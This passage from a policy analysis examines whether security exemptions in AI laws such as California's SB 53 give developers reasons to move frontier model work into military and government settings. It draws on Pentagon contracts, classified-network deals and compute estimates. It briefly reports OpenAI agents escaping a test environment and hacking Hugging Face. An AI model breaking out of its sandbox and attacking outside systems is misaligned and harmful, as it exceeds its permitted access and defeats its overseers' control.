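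The difference probably has a lot to do with customers. A shadow bank can offer the same household the same mortgage, so lending can shift without anyone giving up a market. A manufacturer that moves abroad has to build a new plant, but it can usually ship its goods back. A developer that relies on the EU's exclusion cannot sell the exempt system to civilians, so in this respect AI developers have less reason to move than either the banks or the manufacturers.

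Other differences make movement easier. A developer can copy a trained model to a classified network in hours, while a steelworks takes years to build. An average response of 5 or 9 per cent is also a poor predictor, because the frontier has only a handful of developers. If one of five leading developers moved its main work, a fifth of the frontier would move at once.

### If the law required a licence or imposed a ban

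The laws in force mostly require developers to produce documents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A stricter law would increase the net gain from moving work under an exemption by reducing the civilian revenue a developer has to give up.

The table gives first-year amounts for one model that would earn $2 billion a year from civilian customers. The $200 million contract and the $100 million cost of secure work are unchanged. The table assumes that each law exempts security work. The licence takes six months to obtain, the developer has an 80 per cent chance of getting it, and the application doubles the cost of compliance to $100 million.

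| Civilian law | Gain from moving (C + G) | Cost of moving (R + S) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | $50m + $200m = $250m | $2,000m + $100m = $2,100m | Stay |
| Licence | $100m + $200m = $300m | $800m + $100m = $900m | Apply for the licence |
| Ban | $0 + $200m = $200m | $0 + $100m = $100m | Move |
| Two-year pause | $0 + $200m = $200m | $0 + $100m = $100m | Move, at least until the pause ends |

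Under a ban, the developer moves work under the exemption because it has no civilian revenue left to lose. The same contract that was far too small to matter under reporting duties is then the only income it can earn from the model. The move saves no compliance costs, because there is no lawful civilian version that would have to comply.

Under a licensing regime, most developers would apply for a licence, because approval is worth far more than a defence contract. But a developer that was refused a licence would face the same choice as under a ban. An exemption from licensing could therefore lead developers to supply the military with models that a civilian regulator had judged too dangerous to sell.

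A pause with a security exemption might create the strongest incentive. A developer that kept working under a defence contract would keep its research team together and could return to the civilian market with a better model than its rivals. If that lead brought forward even one year of sales, it would be worth $2 billion in this example, ten times the value of the contract. The exemption would also undo much of the pause's effect, since the research the pause was meant to stop would continue.

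Such laws are under discussion. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends mandatory state standards, independent testing at every stage from training onward, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These are recommendations, but Newsom has already signed two narrower bills: SB 813, on organisations that independently verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

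A cap on recursive self-improvement would apply to research, which earns no civilian revenue directly, so a developer could move that research under an exemption without losing customers. If California adopted the cap and kept SB 53's clause on conflicting federal contracts, a developer might gain more from one well-chosen contract term than from everything the present law lets it leave out.

### Cheaper ways to avoid scrutiny

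A developer can avoid much outside scrutiny by not releasing a new model. It can still use the model in its own research and keep selling its older ones, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. It also needs no staff with security clearances.

Staff at the leading developers are discussing something similar. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of charts that Anthropic published in December, identifies three unreleased internal models, from August, September and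 November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

Mills's article shows that internal use is a realistic alternative to release, but it is not evidence that either company held models back to avoid a law. Her sources were worried that they could not control the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

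California's SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but its reporting duty is limited. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Mills attributes the hack to unreleased models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI therefore fell outside the reporting duty without needing a security exemption.

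Some developers voluntarily give outsiders access. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of such an evaluation, reports on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore learn that METR saw the evidence, but they cannot check its reasoning.

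Developers can also try to weaken the law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed. Successful lobbying cuts compliance costs for every product, including those with civilian customers, and does not require the developer to build secure rooms. If a company only wants to spend less on compliance, a defence-only model seems unlikely to be the better investment.

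The appeal of these alternatives depends on the law. California's recommendations propose independent testing from training onward, which would make internal use less private. If lawmakers removed that privacy but kept a broad security exemption, the exemption would become more valuable to developers than it is now, even with its wording unchanged.

### How often does the training threshold apply?

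Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that many of the most capable models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's and New York's laws begin to apply, so developers don't need an exemption for them.

The disclosures accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point and said people tend to overestimate the computing power behind the company's models.

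McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That is close to how SB 53 counts computation, but the two may differ when a developer builds on an earlier model. SB 53 adds the computation used for the earlier model, and McCandlish's brief statement does not make clear whether Anthropic's totals always do.

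The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If one of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and needs a safety framework, but it does not have to publish a report for a new model below that threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, associates leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks and Anthropic could both be right if he meant only the largest models.

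The threshold may come to exclude more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger, but most of those it released in 2026 were still under the threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* partly explains this by developers' heavy spending on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to long runs. The computing power used in those experiments does not count towards the size of the final model. Nesov guesses that recent improvements have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If so, a developer could now match a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations with about 10^26, which is California's threshold.

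A specialist contractor that has only trained models with 4 × 10^25 operations would gain nothing from the security provisions in SB 53, because its models fall below that law's compute threshold. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, so the contractor would face the heavier European duties if it placed the same models on the EU market. An exemption from those duties could benefit it, if the AI Act's military exclusion covers models at all.

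Lowering the American thresholds would bring more models under the law, so more developers could gain from an exemption. Sacks objects that a proposed threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss tracks a model's ability more closely than computing power does, but Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

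### Why developers take defence work anyway

Reporting laws burden developers so little that other motives probably explain most of their defence work. One is revenue, though a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million would equal at most about 1 per cent of the example company's sales. A developer might accept a small first contract because it expects much larger ones.

Defence work also gives a company access to officials and to unusual data. The data is of limited use because a developer generally cannot put classified material into a product for the public. Access to officials may be worth more, since the government that buys the models also decides how to regulate them.

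Patriotism is harder to assess because it is also a good argument for lighter rules. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and argues that companies use national security strategically to resist regulation. The people who make such arguments may sincerely believe them. But if defence work earns a company goodwill that later weakens a civilian law, the work reduces oversight without any security exemption.

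Governments can also pressure a company to cooperate, for example by threatening to stop buying its other products. The value of a contract to that company then includes the business it would lose by refusing, which could be worth far more than the contract itself.

Developers do not always want weaker rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came after OpenAI's own models had hacked Hugging Face, so the company may have been repairing its reputation or trying to shape a change it expected anyway. Still, a company trying mainly to escape regulation would have had little reason to ask for more.

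A company that wants revenue will sell the same model to as many customers as it can, military and civilian. A company under pressure will sign after a threat, perhaps on terms it had earlier refused. A patriotic company may accept work that loses money. None of these motives gives a developer much reason to withdraw a profitable model from civilian sale. If a developer did that with no safety concern or contract term requiring it, the exemption would be the most likely explanation.

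## What have AI companies agreed to build for defence departments?

The most detailed public record of frontier developers' military work concerns the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, hosts the documents online. Under the agreements, the companies mostly advise the Pentagon, build prototypes and give it access to their best models. Some of the work changes the models, but the government has redacted much of the detail of that work.

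### How a prototype agreement works

All four companies signed prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence, a defence news site, describes these as legally binding instruments that let the Pentagon fund research and prototypes without following all the rules for traditional contracts. The looser rules are meant to attract companies that do not normally sell to the military. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal procurement records, lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards and not subject to a subcontracting plan. These exemptions apply to purchasing rules and do not release OpenAI from any AI law.

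A prototype agreement can lead to a far larger contract without a second competition. US law lets the Pentagon award follow-on production to the same company if it chose the company through competition and the company successfully completed the prototype. Suppose the army holds a competition and pays the winner $2 million for a prototype tool that sorts repair records. If the prototype succeeds, the army can buy the tool for every base without inviting rival bids. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competitively awarded, so OpenAI appears to meet the first condition.

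### Ceilings and commitments

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced in July 2025 that each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the Pentagon may spend. Its actual commitments are much smaller. According to HigherGov, the Pentagon had committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI when its agreement began in June 2025 and a total of $1,999,999 by the end of March 2026, or 1 per cent of the ceiling. By then it had also extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

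A second HigherGov record shows a July 2025 agreement with AIQ Phase LLC that has the same ceiling and $1,999,998 committed. The terms and date suggest the agreement belongs to one of the other three developers, though none of their names appears in the record.

Public records may not show all of the money. OpenAI also had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* describes this as the company's largest public payout from the federal government, but viewing the disclosure requires a government login. Poulson also says false subcontract entries have made the procurement database less reliable. The database may also omit payments for classified work.

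At the sums on record, developers have almost no financial reason to move work. The hypothetical developer in the worked example would spend $100 million a year on secure facilities and staff and save $50 million a year on compliance. A commitment of $2 million over two years adds $1 million a year, so moving a model would lose $49 million a year even if it had no civilian revenue to lose. A real developer would presumably spend far less to serve so small a contract, but then it could not move much work. If the Pentagon spent the whole ceiling over two years, moving would be profitable only for a model that earned less than $50 million a year from civilian customers.

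The chance of a follow-on production contract is a better reason to sign than an exemption from AI law. A company can win that contract by building something the military wants to keep using, whether or not the work is exempt.

### What the four companies agreed to do

The contracts call broadly for prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from combat to logistics. Much of the early work is finding out where the models would be useful. Calibre Defence reports that Anthropic was to help the Pentagon identify areas where frontier AI could make a significant difference, and then build working prototypes. The Washington Times reports that OpenAI described a similar task in administration. Identifying uses helps the Pentagon decide what to buy, but it does not make any model more capable.

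Under all four agreements, the companies and the Pentagon also share information with each other. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, provide case studies and technology forecasts, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. They also run simulated scenarios with military staff. Google agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI as well, and to brief officials, sometimes in classified sessions, on how US adversaries use AI.

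In return, the companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, and benchmark datasets, which are collections of test tasks with a way to score the answers. Some of this material is meant "to inform development / release of technologies", so the military can influence models that the companies also sell to civilians. For example, a developer might learn from a benchmark that its model misreads abbreviations in supply reports, and fix the fault in its next commercial release. The training for that fix would still take place in the company's ordinary setting, under civilian law.

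The companies also agreed to forecast risks from upcoming models and warn the Pentagon about them, under contracts that refer to frontier developers' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this creates a conflict of interest. In her view, companies have offered little evidence in their forecasts and have favoured speculative risks that suit them, and independent assessment would serve the public better.

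Her objection is strongest if the Pentagon relies on forecasts instead of tests. The company training an unreleased model usually knows more about it than anyone else, so its forecast is useful, but a buyer would want to check it. When DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, asked the CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, the office did not give a fully transparent answer.

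The closest the contracts come to frontier capability work is "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This could mean that a company trains a model further on military examples, that engineers rewrite a model's instructions and connect it to new tools, or just that military users report faults for the company to fix later. In all four contracts, refinement is something the Pentagon hopes the exchange of information will allow, which leaves the companies a lot of room to decide what it involves.

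Calibre Defence reports that Anthropic's prototypes would be fine-tuned on Defense Department data. Fine-tuning is further training, so this adaptation counts as frontier capability work.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that company engineers are working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The released tasks are good evidence of a close working relationship, but weaker evidence of what the resulting systems do, because the same contracts cover logistics and administration, and the term "autonomous systems" could describe either a drone or freight-booking software.

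### What the government redacted

As the projects grew, the Pentagon added deliverables to the contracts. The government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Corporate confidentiality is not a national security reason, since a company can also request it to protect trade secrets in a civilian contract.

The redactions matter most for the "Mission Models" named in OpenAI's documents. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that defines these as models designed for national security uses and lists their testing, evaluation and refinement among OpenAI's deliverables. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and deny ever agreeing to its wording on refusals. But the agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 also has a "Mission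 Models" heading, and the government has redacted all the text beneath it.

The signed agreement therefore covers some work on national security models. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI trains those models separately, changes the safeguards on a commercial model or mainly tests its existing models. Separate training would be evidence that frontier capability work had moved, but testing alone would not.

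The February agreement also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. That difference may mean very little, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements when it published.

The confusion over the draft is a reason to treat the whole collection with some care. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. If the Pentagon released one draft by mistake, it may have released others.

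### From prototypes to classified networks

The 2025 agreements paid for prototypes. In 2026 the Pentagon sought to expand them so that it could use the companies' models across its classified networks. Anthropic refused the terms in a dispute over usage limits, and OpenAI signed on 27 February.

OpenAI's amendment allows the company to place engineers inside the military to help government staff install and use its models. They can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field, and at lower levels. The job description allows them to support deployment, for example by helping a headquarters search its own reports. It does not clearly rule out retraining the model on those reports, which would be adaptation inside a classified setting.

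OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the models run only in the cloud, with safety systems that the company operates and updates. The military therefore does not receive a copy to run on a drone or a laptop. The company also says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

OpenAI's classified deployment began as an amendment to a prototype agreement, so the company might try to use SB 53's exception for models supplied mainly for development or evaluation. That argument would be hard to make, because OpenAI described the agreement in its statement as being for "deploying advanced AI systems in classified environments". Nothing in the statement suggests that OpenAI relies on the exception.

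On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with more companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. It first named seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026), so some accounts give seven and others eight. The original seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and a start-up called Reflection. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the official release from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies. That label is generous because, although OpenAI, Google and SpaceX train frontier models, Oracle mainly sells databases and cloud computing, and Nvidia is best known for chips.

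Reflection differs from the other companies. In a letter to the defence secretary that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon had chosen a company that had yet to release any AI model publicly. If Reflection's first model went only to the military, the company would fit the concern about hidden frontier development better than the others do. But an agreement does not show that Reflection had delivered a model, and a start-up with no product on sale has no civilian business to withdraw from. It may have found a government customer before it was ready to serve the public.

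Less is public about the May agreements than about the 2025 ones. Warren writes that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She requested the full contract terms and asked whether they were the same for all eight companies and how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different models for a given task. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies agreed to refine models, as OpenAI did, or only to supply them.

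The Pentagon probably used Anthropic's models much as other large customers do, judging by how quickly it replaced them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September 2026. He said that everything running through software from the contractor Palantir, including the Maven Smart System for analysing intelligence, had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The change would likely have taken longer if the military had depended on abilities that Anthropic developed only for classified use. But Michael had an obvious interest in making the switch sound easy, and he gave no measure of how well the replacements performed beyond saying that users liked them.

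### GenAI.mil and the government versions

Most military staff use AI for unclassified work. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini for Government. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data but not for classified data. In its May announcement, the Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months.

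The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a familiar commercial product inside a secure environment. It offers chat, file handling, shared projects and custom assistants, with more features to come, and supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. One suggested use is filling in travel forms. Vincent calls the portal's models "government-tuned", but the press release she quotes in her earlier article says only that ChatGPT Mil is "tailored to warfighter needs". That phrase could mean anything from a shorter list of features to a retrained model.

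Anthropic was more specific about Claude Gov, the models for national security customers that it announced in June 2025. It said they refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at interpreting intelligence documents and languages important to security agencies. These changes affect what the models can and will do, so making Claude Gov was frontier capability work. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI also promised custom models for national security when it launched OpenAI for Government the same month.

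Anthropic said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. Outsiders can check such a statement only if the company publishes results for the government version itself. The report on a commercial model is a poor substitute if the two versions refuse different requests, because much of safety testing measures refusals. OpenAI's statement on its classified deployment describes safeguards in some detail but gives no test results.

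Government versions of AI tools can also lag behind commercial ones. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home achieves as much as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or use it inside an email inbox. This is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of thousands of agents that the Pentagon reported, unless most of those are simple assistants with saved instructions. The account comes from one anonymous person using an unclassified service, and classified systems may be better. Still, if the most advanced work were moving into government, we would not expect its staff to have better tools at home.

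### A European comparison

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer. It gives the armed forces and several public bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control.

This arrangement is a more direct test of the EU's exclusion than the American ones, because Mistral sells its models in the EU. A version supplied only to the ministry would be exempt from the AI Act's duties on systems, but Mistral would gain little, because the commercial model it is built on would still be subject to the duties on models.

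### Which stage does each activity concern?

The table sorts the known activities by the stage of a model's life. None of them is pretraining.

| Activity | Stage | Frontier capability work? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing uses, seminars, advice on strategy | None | No |
| Risk forecasting and simulated scenarios | Related to safety testing, but no model need be tested | No |
| Military benchmarks and briefings for companies | May guide further training | Only if the developer uses them to improve a model |
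| "Iterative refinement" of frontier models | Further training or adaptation, depending on what the phrase covers | Probably |
| Anthropic's prototypes, fine-tuned on Pentagon data | Adaptation | Yes |
| OpenAI's Mission Models | Testing and adaptation | Refinement is; testing is not |
| Claude Gov | Adaptation | Yes |
| OpenAI engineers placed with military units | Deployment | Only if they change the model |
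| Classified-network agreements and GenAI.mil | Deployment | Not in themselves |

Adapting models is thus the only frontier capability work that developers have clearly agreed to do for the Pentagon. A company can adapt a model for the military without losing civilian revenue, because it can keep selling the original to everyone else. Security exemptions can therefore reduce oversight of the adapted version even where they give the company no reason to move existing work into a less overseen setting.

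### Did the companies sign to avoid a law?

OpenAI's public reasons for working with the US military do not include a legal exemption. In its February statement, OpenAI said that the military needs strong AI models because potential adversaries are adopting the technology, and that the company wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI developers. The Intercept's account of the released contracts does not mention an exemption as a motive either. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

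This silence is only weak evidence, because a company that wanted to avoid a safety law would be unlikely to say so publicly, and contracts rarely record why the parties signed them.

The dates are somewhat more informative. OpenAI's agreement began in June 2025 and the others followed in July, before California enacted SB 53 in September. The companies could have anticipated the law, since the bill was already before the legislature, but they could not have known its final exemptions. The EU's AI Act was already in force, but even without its exclusion for military systems, it would not normally apply to a model that an American company supplied only to the Pentagon for use in the United States.

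The classified-network agreements came after SB 53, California's reporting law, took effect in January 2026, but for OpenAI, Google and xAI they extended projects that had started the previous summer. OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified deployment earlier because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It then signed at the height of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The Pentagon's sudden need for another supplier explains the rush better than SB 53, which had been in force for eight weeks.

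## Has the training of frontier models moved into government settings?

There is no public evidence that any developer has pretrained a frontier model in a government facility. The US government's AI computers are far smaller than the developers' own, and its main AI science programme mostly builds specialised models or adapts existing ones. Further training of existing models could move into government settings much more easily. The Pentagon has planned to let companies train models on classified data, and such training could take as little as a few dozen chips.

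### Company models at the national laboratories

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, three of which work on nuclear weapons. The laboratories are the most likely place for a government training run because they already have supercomputers, secure buildings and staff with clearances.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. OpenAI had already trained the model elsewhere, so this was deployment. Under OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, by contrast, the models run only in a cloud with safety systems that the company operates. A laboratory that hosts a model on its own machine could more easily train that copy further, if the developer allows it.

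### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, with the Energy Department in charge. A year later, it still aimed to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The founding order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for computers "capable of supporting large-scale model training", which could include training a frontier model. But the models it lists are "domain-specific foundation models", which learn from the data of one scientific field.

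Many of these will be surrogate models, which imitate a slow simulation. Researchers run the simulation many times, train a neural network on the results, and use the network to get approximate answers thousands of times faster. Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission* describes one such project at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which is expected to cut a study of the Texas electricity grid from 20 years of computing to two months. A model that only predicts power flows is not a frontier model, even if it was trained on a very large computer.

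Darío Gil, who leads the mission, also wants to customise frontier models for physics, chemistry and other sciences. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), he ranks these models among the most important measures of success. Customising a general model counts as frontier capability work because it extends what the model can do, though it probably begins with a model that a company has already pretrained.

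The Genesis Mission awards so far look like ordinary science funding. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for projects largely at national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. Los Alamos and Sandia, both weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve more awards worth $159 million. One team will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that others can train models on it. The department now calls AI "Super Intelligence", which makes this work sound closer to the frontier than it is. These twelve awards average about $13 million, less than Anthropic spent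 on training Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025.

Some resources are moving from the companies to the government. Eleven companies have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Computing credits usually pay for time on a company's machines. If these credits do, they will bring government research into commercial data centres, the opposite of the movement that critics of security exemptions fear.

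The order provides little oversight of the models. Its security rules cover classification, cybersecurity and the vetting of users. The Energy Secretary must report every year to the President on the platform's capabilities, research results and partnerships, but the report need not cover tests for dangerous abilities. Gil told FedScoop that some models will be open-weight and others classified, so outsiders will be able to check some more than others. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so some Genesis models may get more outside scrutiny than a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers.

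### Could a frontier training run fit on a government computer?

The mission's first supercomputer, Lux, is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and was live by November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the Energy Department and the chipmaker AMD, and it entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers at number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). That rank is a poor guide to how Lux compares with other machines for AI training, because the list measures the high-precision arithmetic that simulations need and AI developers seldom submit their largest clusters.

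The number and speed of the chips are more useful. Power Magazine puts Lux at roughly 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, each can perform 5 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision suited to training, so the whole machine peaks at about 5 × 10^19. An earlier forecast by the laboratory's director supports this figure. He expected Lux to have three times the AI performance of El Capitan, which had reached 1.67 × 10^19 on an AI benchmark (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

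Training runs never reach the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If Lux managed a third of its peak, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^19 ÷ 3) = 6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 70 days.

Lux could therefore train a model at the threshold in ten weeks if nobody else used the machine. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed less computation than the threshold. A lack of computing power no longer rules out training a strong general model at a national laboratory.

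Commercial sites still have far more power capacity than government ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Its estimates are 946 megawatts for Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, and 824 for OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene. Energy Department supercomputers used to draw 30 to 50 megawatts.

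Epoch AI also compares sites by how many Nvidia H100 chips would provide the same computing power. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months. At that rate, the record would have reached about 1.3 million by November 2026. Lux has the equivalent of about 25,000. The table uses these estimates and again assumes that each machine achieves a third of its peak performance. It also assumes that a 100,000-GPU cluster planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois will have chips as fast as those in Lux.

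| Machine | H100 equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (2026) | 25,000 | 70 days | 23 months |
| Large Argonne cluster (planned for 2027) | 250,000 | 7 days | 70 days |
| Largest commercial site (November 2026, from the trend) | 1.3 million | 32 hours | 13 days |

The Argonne cluster could handle a run of 10^27 operations, about the size that David Sacks associates with leading models. But if the commercial trend continues, the largest company site will be nearly twenty times as powerful as Argonne's by the end of 2027. Governments also build slowly. In October 2025, Lux was due within six months, but if it took until November 2026 to open, the computing power of the largest company site would have more than tripled in the meantime.

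The Energy Department has other machines on the way, including a second Argonne cluster of about 10,000 GPUs and two Los Alamos systems described in *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (Department of Energy, 2026). The two 10,000-GPU clusters would have about 20,000 GPUs between them, far fewer than SpaceX's AI business, which planned in September to add 660,000 by the end of the year for a total of nearly 1.44 million (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*).

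These estimates cover only the final training run, and developers also spend heavily on experiments beforehand. A laboratory that gave Lux to one company for ten weeks would have to turn away the scientists it was built for. A developer with a gigawatt site has little reason to ask a laboratory for computer time, unless the government wants the model trained on data that cannot leave a secure building.

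### Training on classified data

Government systems usually keep secret documents separate from the model. Fortune (2026) describes the standard method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a secure library and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The model uses the passages to answer, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.

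In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let companies train models on classified data. The report relied on a defence official and two people familiar with such operations, and the Pentagon did not comment. Part of it appears in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The training would happen in a data centre accredited for classified projects, where staff would pair a copy of a company's model with the data. In rare cases, company employees with clearances might see the data.

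The Decoder reports that OpenAI and xAI might take part in the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data, which could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon intended to first measure how well models performed after training on unclassified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the appeal is that a model trained on classified data could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations the public record does not cover.

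The retrained weights would almost certainly have to stay in the accredited data centre, so the developer could not copy them to its commercial servers. Models can memorise and repeat passages from their training data, so security officers would have to treat the weights as at least as secret as the documents they were trained on. The Pentagon would still own the data, but that does not determine who would own the new weights or whether the developer could insist on changing or withdrawing them.

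Secret weights also make independent testing harder. A researcher without a clearance could not query the model, because any output might contain classified information. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, so people with clearances would need to test the classified copy separately.

No public source confirms that the training of frontier models in government settings has begun. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements cover deployment on classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*), and the redacted "Mission Models" section of OpenAI's contract does not settle the question. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that training has not begun, since the Pentagon might well classify its start.

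### How few chips further training needs

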